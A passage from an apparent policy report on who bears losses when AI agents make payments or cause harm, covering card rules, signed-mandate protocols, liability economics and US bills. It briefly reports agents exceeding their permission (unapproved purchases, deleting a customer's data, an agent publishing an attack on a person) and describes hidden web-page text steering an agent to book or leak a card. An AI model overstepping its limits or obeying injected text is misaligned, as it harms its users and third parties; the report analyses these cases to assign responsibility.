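The directive also gives customers eight weeks to claim refunds of some payments they did authorise. The payment must have gone through the seller, the customer must not have agreed to an exact amount, and the charge must be more than they could reasonably have expected. It is unclear whether the hotel booking qualifies, because the agent gave the hotel an exact amount but the traveller's instruction to the agent was looser, and either could count as the authorisation. EU lawmakers agreed on a replacement for these rules in November 2025, but it doesn't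 apply yet.

### The $600 room, three ways

Suppose first that the traveller asked for a room under $250 and the agent misread the price. If the agent paid with a debit card, the traveller probably bears the whole loss, because they gave the agent the card. With a credit card, the bank may decide that the agent had apparent authority, since the hotel received an ordinary order from a signed-in customer. The traveller could instead claim that they never accepted the room. Goodwin expects merchants to bear the loss in practice when such claims succeed, but this hotel has a good defence because it sold exactly what it advertised. It is unclear under the rules whether the traveller or the hotel bears the loss, and the bank has no way to charge the agent's developer.

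American Express went further in April 2026, when it announced that it would cover eligible cardholders if a registered AI agent makes a mistake, provided the cardholder approved the agent and the agent sent a signed record of what the cardholder wanted. American Express could promise this without the agreement of thousands of other banks because it runs its own closed network. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, points out that the announcement doesn't mention how merchants will be treated.

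In the second version, the traveller asks only for "a nice room near Central Park". The $600 booking is then almost certainly authorised under both American and European rules, so the traveller pays. That seems fair for the price, because nobody else knew the budget. It is less clear who should bear the loss from the non-refundable rate, because many people would expect an assistant to check with them before accepting one. Goodwin gives a similar example, in which an agent books a flight connection that leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every stated condition but is nearly useless. Payment law doesn't settle a dispute between the user and the company that supplied the agent. A court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, and what records survive.

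In the third version, hidden text on a web page manipulates the agent. If the text makes the agent reveal the card number and a criminal then uses it, the charge is unauthorised and the $50 limits apply. But if the text makes the agent book the room itself, the traveller gave the card to the party that used it, so Regulation E's exception may apply despite the deception. A credit card customer has a better argument against a hotel that planted the text, because a seller can't rely on an appearance of authority that it faked. The argument is weaker if a stranger hid the text in a guest review without the hotel's knowledge. In either case, the traveller needs evidence of the text, which may disappear before the card statement arrives.

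### Why merchants often pay

When a bank reverses a disputed card payment, it takes the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. For online sales, the merchant normally bears losses from fraud unless the cardholder completed an identity check such as 3-D Secure, which moves the loss to the card issuer. Agents often can't complete that check. FBT Gibbons explains that the issuer's software flags the agent's request as suspicious because it comes from a data centre with no typing or screen activity, and then requires a code or fingerprint that the agent can't supply.

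Merchants also lose much of their usual evidence. The internet address and device details may belong to the agent developer, and there may be no browsing history to show that a person chose the item.

Repeated disputes can threaten a merchant's ability to accept cards. Visa's monitoring programme generally applies to merchants whose fraud and dispute records number at least 1,500 a month and equal at least 1.5% of sales. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, a shop has disputes on 0.6% of its ordinary orders. If agents place a fifth of all orders and customers dispute 6% of those, the overall rate rises to 1.68%. No public figures show how often customers dispute agents' purchases, and Chargeflow sells a remedy for disputes. Still, the possibility of such a rise gives merchants a reason to block agents even if they don't want to exclude a competitor.

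### How a signed limit would stop the booking

Payment companies have responded with systems that record what the customer allowed. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and now develops it with the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the technical specification, describes one mandate for the order and another for the payment. If the traveller wants the agent to book while they are away, the process works roughly like this:

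1. The agent drafts both mandates with limits, such as one room in New York for under $250.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the traveller, who signs them. The mandates name the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent chooses a room, and the booking site signs a checkout that states what it is selling and at what price.
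4. The agent signs final mandates that match this checkout.
5. The company that holds the card details, and sometimes the card network, checks the payment against the traveller's limits before releasing a way to pay.
6. The booking site checks the order against the limits too, and completes the sale only if it passes.

The $600 room booking fails at step 5, whether the agent misread the price or followed hidden instructions. Before any money moves, AP2 uses ordinary code outside the agent software to compare the checkout price with the traveller's price limit. This is considerably better than relying on an instruction in a chat window.

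Even with a signed mandate that caps the price at $250, hidden text could steer the agent to a bad room for $249. If the traveller never set a price, the software has no price limit to check. The agent also drafts the limits that the traveller signs. If it wrote $2,500 instead of $250 and the traveller approved without reading, the mandate would pass every check and be good evidence against the traveller. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that people will approve without reading fairly often.

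If the traveller is present, they can see the final checkout and sign that instead, much as they would in an ordinary online purchase.

### What the other systems check

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to FBT Gibbons, the agent's message to a merchant under the protocol has three signed parts. The first proves that Visa's network has approved the agent, the second links it to an existing customer, and the third protects the payment details. If the agent tries to exceed the customer's spending settings, the system rejects the payment before the bank authorises it.

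Mastercard's Agent Pay issues a substitute card number, called a token, that only one registered agent can use. It also records what the customer meant to buy. The bank can cancel the token without replacing the card.

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, built the Agentic Commerce Protocol around a token that works at only one shop and for one cart total. The token keeps the real card number away from the model and prevents the shop from charging more than the total. It doesn't necessarily enforce the traveller's budget, because if the agent puts a $600 room in the cart, the token allows a $600 charge.

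| System | Signature or token | Limit | How the permission ends | Who bears the loss from an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Customer signs the limits or the final order; merchant signs the checkout; agent signs if the customer is away | Whatever the customer signed | It expires | Not assigned |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent signs its identity, its link to the customer and the payment details | The customer's spending settings | Instructions expire; Visa can disqualify the agent's provider | Not assigned by the protocol; Visa's general rules make the cardholder responsible |
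| Agent Pay | Mastercard issues a token for one registered agent | Which agent can pay, with a record of the intended purchase | The bank can cancel the token | Not assigned in Mastercard's public rules |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The payment company issues a token | One shop and one cart total | The token expires, or its issuer revokes it | Merchant handles refunds and chargebacks |

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, uses tokens from the card networks but requires a person to approve every purchase. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. If an important detail changes, the user must approve the purchase again. After approving a purchase this specifically, the traveller would find it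 hard to deny having authorised the $600 charge.

At launch the Wallet accepted credit cards but not debit or virtual cards, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026). Its users therefore have the stronger rights under Regulation Z, but they can't protect themselves by using a virtual card with a $250 limit.

Users may not always have to approve each purchase. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy within set spending limits, categories or periods. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) welcomes this change, arguing that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just a faster checkout button. It also points out that a signature can prove what the user authorised, but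 not that the agent understood the user's wishes or acted in the user's interest.

### Visa's 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible

Visa released rules for agents in April 2026, becoming the first of the two largest card networks to include them in its public rulebook. Chargeflow describes the edition of 24 October, which requires companies that provide agents that make payments to verify the cardholder's identity and consent, put an expiry date on instructions, and buy only within the cardholder's criteria. They must also keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. Goodwin adds that they must register with Visa and keep records of what the customer authorised.

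A $600 booking against a $250 limit would breach one of these oversight duties. But rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for anything the agent's provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Visa can remove a provider from its programme, but the rules don't require the provider to refund the cardholder.

The rule's effect on disputes is uncertain. Visa hasn't created a separate dispute procedure for agents or explained how a bank should weigh the new rule against an ordinary complaint. A card network also can't take away the customer's rights under Regulation Z. The rule will probably matter most when a customer denies authorising a purchase but the merchant can show that a registered agent made it.

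Visa could instead have made the companies that provide agents pay when their software exceeds a signed limit, since it now has rules for those companies. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists how liability is allocated among the things that still have to evolve. EMVCo, the standards body that the major card networks own, published a draft framework for agent payments in September 2026, but it doesn't address liability. Wagman thinks private standards are weak on this point because each company that helps write them would prefer someone else to bear the loss.

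### The chip-card precedent

The card industry has reassigned losses before, when it moved from magnetic stripes to chips. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so criminals can copy it onto a fake card. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes a copy useless in a chip terminal. But this protection required banks to issue chip cards and shops to buy chip terminals. American shops had little reason to buy them, because the issuing bank usually bore the loss from a counterfeit card.

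On 1 October 2015 the major card networks changed this in the United States. If a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop that couldn't read chips, the shop now bore the loss. If the shop had a chip terminal, the bank that issued the card still bore the loss, whether or not the card had a chip.

By Visa's own figures, the number of American merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million by June 2019, about 80% of storefronts. Visa also reported that losses from counterfeit cards in March 2019 were 87% lower than in September 2015 at merchants that had upgraded, and 62% lower across all merchants. A change this fast would be hard to explain without the new rule, though many banks and shops would have switched eventually.

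Criminals also moved to remote purchases, mostly online, where the chip gave no protection. The Federal Reserve's payments study estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Some of that rise came from the growth of online shopping rather than from the rule, but total card fraud did not fall in that first year.

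The networks also made an exception where the upgrade was expensive. They gave petrol stations until 2017 to fit chip readers to their pumps, then postponed the deadline to 2020 and again to April 2021.

A similar rule could apply to agents. If a company's agent paid without a limit signed by the customer, the company would bear the loss from a mistaken purchase. If the agent sent a signed limit and the merchant ignored it, the merchant would bear the loss. If both checked the limit and the purchase was within it, the customer would bear the loss. This rule would settle the traveller's case when the limit was clear, and give each company a reason to adopt the technology. It wouldn't settle the case of the vague instruction, because the agent could book the wrong room while staying within a valid signed limit.

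The move to online fraud also suggests that a strict rule for registered agents could lead some developers to avoid registering and have their agents enter the customer's saved card on an ordinary checkout page. The merchant might then not know that an agent was involved.

### Harms outside the card networks

The chip rule depended on conditions that are rare elsewhere. The networks had contracts, through the banks, with almost every shop that took cards. They could tell from the transaction record whether the shop had used a chip, and move the loss through an existing system. The size of the loss was also clear: the price of the purchase.

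Some payments don't meet these conditions. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay websites automatically with stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons notes that these payments settle instantly and that neither the customer nor a bank has a right to reverse them. The stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze or unwind a transfer, but usually does so only after a government request. If the traveller's agent paid for the room this way, the traveller would have to ask the hotel for a refund or sue.

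Deleted data is a promising case for a comparable rule, because Railway had a contract with PocketOS and could have written one into it. Railway might bear the loss if it deleted data without a delay, and PocketOS might bear it if PocketOS had turned the delay off. Either would be easy to check in the records. But Railway would have to volunteer for this liability, whereas the card networks imposed the chip rule on banks and shops that needed access to their systems. The parties would also have to agree on what three months of bookings were worth.

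The payment precedent is least useful for Shambaugh. No network connected him to the agent's operator, no technical standard separates fair criticism from defamation, and a chargeback can't undo an article's effect on people who have already read it. Hugging Face was in a similar position because it had no contract covering an attack by OpenAI's test agents.

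## Which liability rule would give the right party a reason to act?

The card networks could impose the chip-card rule through their contracts. Elsewhere, a court or legislature has to decide who pays for an agent's mistake, and the rule it chooses affects how careful everyone is before a mistake happens. Economists compare liability rules by adding what people spend on precautions to the harm that still happens, and they prefer the rule with the lowest total.

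### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Under an earlier formula from Judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. To apply the formula, a court has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works.

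*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed that courts ask the easier question of which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party pays for the harm and decides for itself which precautions are worth taking.

Which party is best placed to prevent harm from an agent depends on the harm. Railway could delay deletions for all its customers with one change to its software, while PocketOS was better placed to find the key in its own code. Only the company that trains a model can make it less likely to follow instructions in hidden text. The test works best when one party clearly stands out, but several parties could have prevented many of the harms that agents cause.

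### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of costing its user $1,000 through a mistaken purchase, so the expected loss is $50 per user. For simplicity, one company, the provider, trains the model and builds the agent. It can monitor the agent for $6 per user, which halves the chance of a loss. The platform can add a cap for $4, which cuts the chance by 60%. The user can review the agent's work, which takes $25 worth of time and cuts the chance by 80%.

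The effects multiply, so if the provider monitors and the platform adds a cap, the chance falls to 5% × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. The expected loss is then $10 and the precautions cost $10, for a total of $20, and no other combination is cheaper. Adding the user's review would cost another $25 and reduce the expected loss by only $8.

| Rule | Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
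| No care by anyone, for comparison | Nobody | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| User bears the loss | User | $25 | $10 | $35 |
| Provider pays for everything | Provider | $6 | $25 | $31 |
| Platform pays for everything | Platform | $4 | $20 | $24 |
| Provider and platform pay half each | Platform | $4 | $20 | $24 |
| Provider pays 65%, platform 35% | Both | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Negligence, with care required of both | Both | $10 | $10 | $20 |

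If the user bears the loss, the user sensibly spends $25 to avoid $40 of expected harm. The provider and the platform lose nothing when the agent goes wrong, so they don't act. The total cost is $35, which is $15 more than necessary.

An equal split between provider and platform does better, but it still doesn't get the provider to act. The platform adds its cap, which reduces the expected loss to $20. Monitoring would reduce that to $10, but the provider pays only half the loss, so it would spend $6 to save $5. The total stays at $24.

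Splitting the loss unequally can give both parties a reason to act. If the provider pays 65% of the loss, monitoring costs it $6 and saves it $6.50. The platform pays the other 35%, so it still saves $5.25 by spending $4. Any provider share between 60% and about 73% works. The provider has to bear the larger share even though the platform is the least-cost avoider, because the provider's precaution prevents less loss per dollar and so needs a stronger incentive. A court that set the shares by instinct could easily give the larger one to the platform.

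Under a negligence rule, each company pays only if it skips the care required of it. A provider that didn't monitor would be liable for the whole remaining expected loss of $20, so it spends the $6 on monitoring. A platform without a cap would be liable for $25, so it spends the $4 on a cap. Since both companies have taken the required care, they owe nothing, and the user bears the remaining $10 loss. The total, including the companies' spending, is $20. Both companies take care because either would otherwise be liable for the whole loss rather than a fraction of it.

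### What drives the result

The total under the negligence rule is $20 only because the court requires the right precautions. If the court also required the user's review, the total would be $37, which is worse than leaving everything to the user.

The result depends just as much on the user's $25, which assumes that the user has to watch everything the agent does. Suppose a single screen showing the price against the budget took $1 worth of time and was just as effective. The best arrangement would then be for the user and the platform to both act, at a total of $9, and provider monitoring would no longer be worth its cost. Making the user bear the loss would bring the total to $11, which is nearly as good. The case for user liability therefore depends on how quickly and how well people can check an agent. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that people check badly when the prompts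 keep coming, though a single price is much easier to check.

The example also assumes that monitoring and caps catch different mistakes. If they mostly catch the same ones, monitoring adds little. It is worth $6 only if it prevents at least 30% of the losses that get past the cap.

Finally, the example assumes the parties don't bargain. If they did, a platform that had to pay for everything could offer the provider, say, $8 to monitor. Both would gain, and the total would again be $20. In practice, Amazon and Perplexity could not even agree that the agent should identify itself.

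### Defendants who can't pay

The example also assumes that whoever is liable can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people who can't pay in full take too little care, and may take up a dangerous activity that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

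Shavell also found that negligence suffers less from this problem than strict liability does. Leaving aside the platform's cap, suppose a small developer builds the agent and could pay only $200 of each $1,000 loss. Under strict liability, monitoring reduces its expected payment from $10 to $5, which is less than the $6 that monitoring costs. Under negligence, monitoring reduces the expected payment from $10 to nothing, so the developer monitors. If it could pay less than $120 per loss, it wouldn't monitor under either rule.

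Strict liability has an advantage over negligence when the defendant can pay. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence for the harm its agent still causes, so it may launch an agent that does more harm than good. Strict liability makes the company pay for that harm, so it has to count the harm when deciding whether to launch.

Some defendants could pay damages, but nobody can find them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates this problem from insolvency, though earlier economists had treated the two as much the same. If victims can identify only one in four of the people responsible, a $1,000 liability deters only as much as a $250 one. For AI agents, the two problems need different remedies. Compulsory insurance helps when a known developer can't pay, but it wouldn't have helped Scott Shambaugh find out who was running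 the agent that attacked him.

### Should the user or deployer pay?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms and Visa's rules make the user responsible for most of an agent's mistakes. Schneier would make the deployer responsible. His argument is stronger for businesses than for consumers, because a business chooses which jobs and how much authority to give an agent.

The main objection for consumers is the $35 in the example. The defenders' best reply is that users will abandon an agent that keeps losing them money, so developers have to invest in safety anyway. That works when customers can compare products, but they can't easily compare agents when developers publish so little about their safety measures. A serious mistake may also be too rare for any one user to learn from.

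American rules on shared fault can make the user's position worse. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses a *Washington Post* reporter whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. OpenAI's safeguard against this failed, but the reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account, so a court might find him partly at fault. In four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing. In another 33 states, victims recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A developer in those 33 states may be able to avoid liability just by showing that the user was about as careless as it was.

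Small deployers have some of the same problems as consumers. In theory, a firm can require its supplier to disclose an agent's known failures. Reed and colleagues doubt that this happens much, because suppliers want to keep such information confidential and the firm may not know what to ask for. They point to a solution from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which makes financial firms ensure that companies running their outsourced services disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers, so a small firm may get protection it could not have negotiated alone.

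Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making similar promises about agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict. The approach also depends on a regulator with power over the customer, and a small software company like PocketOS may not have one.

### Should the provider pay for everything?

Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for advanced AI, mainly with catastrophic harm in mind. Haykel's milder position is that the law should lean towards holding developers liable. Developers control the design, training data and safeguards, while users usually have neither the expertise nor the control to prevent failures.

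Strict liability spares courts from having to work out which precautions the provider should have taken. Under negligence, a developer using the best available checker might owe nothing for the dangerous commands the checker missed. Strict liability would make every miss cost the developer money, giving it a reason to build a better checker.

In the example, though, when the provider pays for everything, the platform has no reason to add its $4 cap, and the total is $31. The cap would save the provider $15, so the provider would be willing to pay for it, but it would have to make a deal with every shop and booking site its agents visit. The user would also have less reason to check the price before approving it. Card law partly addresses this by leaving the cardholder to pay up to $50 of some losses, and a similar sum would give an agent's user a reason to check.

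Providers also object that they would be paying for customers' decisions they can't see. The law could let the provider recover the money from the customer. A narrower rule would avoid the problem by making the provider strictly liable only when the agent exceeds a recorded limit. The court would then only need to compare what the agent did with that limit.

Strict liability fits open-weight models worst. The publisher can't monitor a model once it has been downloaded, so in the example the $6 precaution is unavailable and the best remaining total is $24, with the platform acting alone. Liability could still influence what the publisher does before release, including whether it releases the model at all. Supporters can reply that the publisher chose to give up control and should pay for the consequences. That argument is persuasive if the model itself is dangerous, but much less so if someone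 connects an ordinary model to badly written agent software. A publisher that had to pay for all such cases might stop publishing, and Hugging Face would then not have had the open-weight model it used to investigate the attack on its servers.

### When should the platform pay?

A California appeals court made the argument for platform liability in a 2021 case about a defective hoverboard. An outside seller had shipped it directly to the buyer, but the court held Amazon strictly liable, partly because Amazon was "well situated to take cost-effective measures" against accidents. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that Amazon was not strictly liable because it was not a traditional seller.

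Hua and Spier (2024) worked out when platform liability helps in *Holding Platforms Liable*. In their model, safe and harmful firms join a platform and deal with its users. The harmful firms make more money from each interaction, but do more harm than their business is worth. The platform can deter them by charging more, or audit firms and block the harmful ones. If firms pay in full for the harm they cause, the harmful ones stay away and platform liability is unnecessary. If they can't pay in full, the platform may let them join for the fees unless it is liable too.

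Even then, the platform shouldn't always pay everything the firms can't. Suppose an app store sells agents, and a mistake costs the victim $1,000. Safe agents harm 1% of users and careless ones harm 5%. Careless developers earn $16 more per user, before paying damages, because they skip precautions. If developers can pay only $200 of each loss, then under Hua and Spier's formula the store is liable for $640 of the other $800. If the store were liable for the full $800, it would spend too much on auditing, because it would ignore the profits that blocked developers lose, which the model counts as part of total social welfare.

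Hua and Spier recommend less platform liability when users agree to each transaction, as shoppers do, because a site with a reputation for dangerous goods sells less. If shoppers can see how hard the platform works on safety and take all the harm into account, liability is unnecessary and may be wasteful. But shoppers usually can't see that work, and agents also harm people who never agreed to deal with them.

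The model suits an app store for agents, which can charge developers and inspect their products, but not a booking site that an agent visits through a customer's browser. The booking site has no contract with the developer and may not know the agent is there.

Making such a site strictly liable would also encourage it to block agents. In the worked example, the site's costs would be $24 per user even with its cap in place. If it earned only $15 per user, it would do better to block their agents, even if each user valued the agent at $100. Under negligence, it would have to spend only the $4 on the cap, so it could afford to let the agents in.

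Hua and Spier, by contrast, find that the best level of platform liability stays the same or rises when audits sometimes exclude safe firms. A platform loses revenue whenever it blocks a safe firm, so it tends to audit too little. But this assumes the platform makes money from the firms it admits. Amazon may make more money by excluding an agent that ignores its sponsored listings. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, also finds that platform liability is less likely to benefit consumers when the platform sells its own goods, as Amazon does.

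### A right to use an agent, with conditions

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes limiting over-blocking with a delegation right, which would let account holders authorise software to do what they can already do themselves, within limits and until they withdraw permission. The right wouldn't let an agent scrape the site or get around its security.

Their model has a user, an agent developer and a platform. Each invests in making the agent useful before the three bargain over the gains. If the platform can refuse any agent, the user and the developer get nothing without its consent. They expect the platform to use this power to take a larger share, so they invest less. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, this problem shrinks, but the developer still spends too little on safety because it doesn't bear all the harm its agent causes. Under the third option, certification,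 a platform can't refuse an agent merely for being automated if it meets a published safety standard. The platform may still refuse agents that fail.

In Zhang and Xu's main simulation, welfare falls short of the ideal by 19.5% when the platform decides, 17.5% when the user decides and 9.5% under certification. Certification does better than both alternatives in 13 of 14 versions of the model. But it does so only if the standard is neither too lax nor too strict, and the best standard requires more safety than the developer would choose on its own.

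These figures illustrate the argument but aren't evidence about real markets, because the researchers chose the inputs instead of estimating them. In the main simulation, the expected harm under platform control is only about 0.5% of total welfare. In a scenario based loosely on Amazon and Perplexity, certification adds $3.73 billion a year through more productive investment and only $0.05 billion through lower risk. The model therefore supports letting agents in more strongly than it supports any particular way of making them safe.

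A platform that certifies agents would know its own systems best, but could use safety standards to exclude competitors. A government agency would be more neutral but might update its standards too slowly. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agents it judges.

### Negligence by role

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their model doesn't produce a single best liability rule. They suggest that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. This principle is close to Calabresi's, and they apply it to four parties.

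| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Actions beyond the user's permission; unsafe automation; missing logs; ignoring a withdrawal of permission |
| Platform | Arbitrary refusal of certified agents; failing to record reasons for a refusal; negligent login or interface security |
| User | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent; fraudulent instructions; overriding required warnings |
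| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews; failing to update standards after known risks |

Under this division, the developer would be responsible for a $600 booking that broke a $250 limit, and the traveller wouldn't have to watch the checkout page. But the table doesn't separate the model provider from the agent developer, so it can't settle a dispute between Anthropic and Cursor. Most of the platform's duties concern whom it excludes, and it is unclear whether "interface security" would have required Railway to delay a deletion.

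Reed and colleagues would also divide responsibility according to what each party contributes, knows and can prevent. Their proposals are for regulation, under which the business using the agent would remain the main party responsible and its suppliers would share the duties. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposals would put more duties on AI suppliers such as Microsoft. Reed and colleagues also want supervisors to have live access to logs and possibly the power to suspend an agent, because a review after the event comes too late.

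The main objection to negligence by role is that nobody has settled what reasonable care requires. Reed and colleagues suggest that, for now, an agent should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation. British law already sets a similar standard for self-driving cars. For agents, this standard would be strict in some cases and lax in others. No human assistant would book a $600 room because of white text on a white page, so an agent that did so would fail. But people miss most of the dangerous commands they are asked to approve, so a checker that did no better than a person would meet the standard and still be a poor safeguard. Reed and colleagues expect regulators to raise the standard as the technology improves.

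Evidence is another difficulty. Reed and colleagues warn that companies may prefer not to know, because careful monitoring produces records that show when they should have acted. Haykel would shift the burden of proof to the developer if a victim showed that an agent departed from published safety methods or good industry practice, and that this caused the harm. The developer would then have to prove that it had taken proper care. It would also help to treat missing logs as evidence against the developer, so that it gained nothing by not keeping them.

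Setting a few duties that courts can easily check would avoid much of the uncertainty. A court doesn't need to judge how well the model reasoned to find out whether the software enforced a spending limit or whether a host delayed a deletion. These duties won't cover every failure, and victims would still bear some losses when companies are careful, such as the $10 in the example. But a negligence rule gives both companies a reason to act without making the platform pay for harm by every agent it admits, which is a strong reason to prefer it for platforms.

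### Joint and several liability

Suppose a court finds a deployer 80% responsible for a $1,000 loss and the model provider 20% responsible, but the deployer has only $200. If each owes only its own share, the victim gets $400. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full $1,000 from the provider. The provider can then claim the deployer's share from the deployer, which is called contribution, but it will get only $200 back and end up paying $800.

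The EU's Product Liability Directive uses joint and several liability. Its best feature is that the victim doesn't have to work out how the companies divided the job, or pursue the one with no money. It also gives a large provider a reason to check whom it supplies.

Providers will object that paying $800 for a fifth of the fault is unfair, and that they might stop supplying small businesses to avoid it. The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the insolvent party's share, and the provider was at least partly responsible for the harm and could have required its customer to carry insurance. That reply is convincing if the provider was negligent, but much less so if it had done everything the law required. Joint liability therefore works better alongside clear duties than as a substitute for them.

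The rule also doesn't guarantee the right precautions. If the provider and platform end up splitting every loss equally after claiming contribution, they have the same incentives as under the equal split, and the provider in the worked example still won't monitor.

### Contracts that pass the loss back

A legally liable company may use a contract to pass the loss to someone else. If the provider in the example had to pay for everything but its terms made the user reimburse it, only the user would have a reason to take care, and the total would go back up to $35. Anthropic's consumer terms already make users cover claims related to the agent's actions.

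The liability rule matters less between large companies. If both can pay and both understand the risk, they can agree to put the loss on whoever can prevent it more cheaply, whatever rule a court would otherwise apply. A bank and a cloud company may be able to do this, but a traveller clicking "accept" can't. A small business with $200 could sign an indemnity but couldn't pay a larger claim.

A liability rule for consumer agents therefore needs to ban companies from shifting the loss back to the consumer. The EU directive doesn't let companies use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under it. Businesses could still agree to pass losses to each other, provided that the company passing on the loss has to pay the victim if the other company can't.

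### Can insurance fill the gap?

Insurance could pay victims when a small developer can't, but the developers least able to pay also have the least reason to buy it. A developer that can pay only $200 of a $1,000 loss would be buying insurance mostly to cover the $800 it would never have paid. Shavell found that, below a certain level of wealth, even people who dislike risk will choose not to buy insurance.

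One option is to make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to make people more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take. In the worked example, ignoring the platform's cap, full cover at a fair price would cost the developer $50 per user without monitoring and $25 with it. If the insurer could verify the monitoring, the developer would have a strong reason to spend $6 on it to save $25. If the insurer couldn't, the developer would pay the same premium either way and might not monitor.

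Insurers can verify some precautions for agents quite easily, such as a spending limit in the code or backups that the agent can't reach. It is harder to judge how staff will respond to a warning, as OpenAI's decision to continue its hacking test showed. In 1986, Shavell similarly distinguished safety devices, which an insurer can inspect, from the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which is harder to check.

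Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they would rarely pay for a mistaken purchase even without the exclusion. Specialist cover has also appeared. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters for losses from AI systems that perform badly, and a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits.

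Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. If an insurer covers a thousand small agent developers, nearly all of them probably use models from the same three companies, so a flaw in one model could lead to claims from hundreds of them in the same week.

Zhang and Xu suggest requiring insurance or a bond before certifying high-risk agents. This could work for agents that move money, where the possible loss is fairly easy to estimate and a spending limit can cap it. For agents that can change or delete other people's data, the potential losses are much harder to price. Shavell warns that compulsory cover can keep people with few assets out of an activity. If insurers refused to cover agents with this access to data, the requirement would in effect ban small developers.

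## What would the bills and proposals of 2025 and 2026 change?

Congress could settle who pays for an agent's mistakes, or it could order particular companies to monitor, limit or stop agents before anyone suffers a loss. Its members proposed both approaches in 2025 and 2026, several of them within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. None of their bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reported in September that other AI bills had made little progress this session. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to introduce it again.

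### A right to send an agent

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It was before the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The bill would give people a "right of delegation", requiring large platforms to let a user's chosen agent do what the user can do there, such as shop or change account settings.

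The company offering the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. The platform would have to maintain an interface for registered agents on fair terms, and couldn't favour its own agent over a competitor's. The version Warner released for comment in June applied to platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). That draft would also have let the FTC act against a platform that redesigned its interface to keep agents out.

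At present, an agent that identifies itself to Amazon mostly makes itself easier to block. Under the bill, identifying itself would give the agent a right of access. The summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act*, presents this as a way for start-ups to compete with the largest technology companies. A platform could still set reasonable security standards and refuse agents that broke them, but it would have to report refusals to the FTC. Amazon would no doubt test how far it could use those standards to exclude competitors.

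The bill assumes that agents will use a separate interface, and doesn't deal with agents that work through the user's own browser session, as Comet does. It therefore wouldn't settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, though it might make the dispute less important by giving Perplexity another way to access Amazon's platform.

In exchange for access, the agent's provider would owe the user duties like those of a trustee, and no contract could waive them. The provider would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records of the agent's actions. It couldn't use the user's data for advertising. These duties would be a large change, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms put most of the responsibility for an agent's actions on the user.

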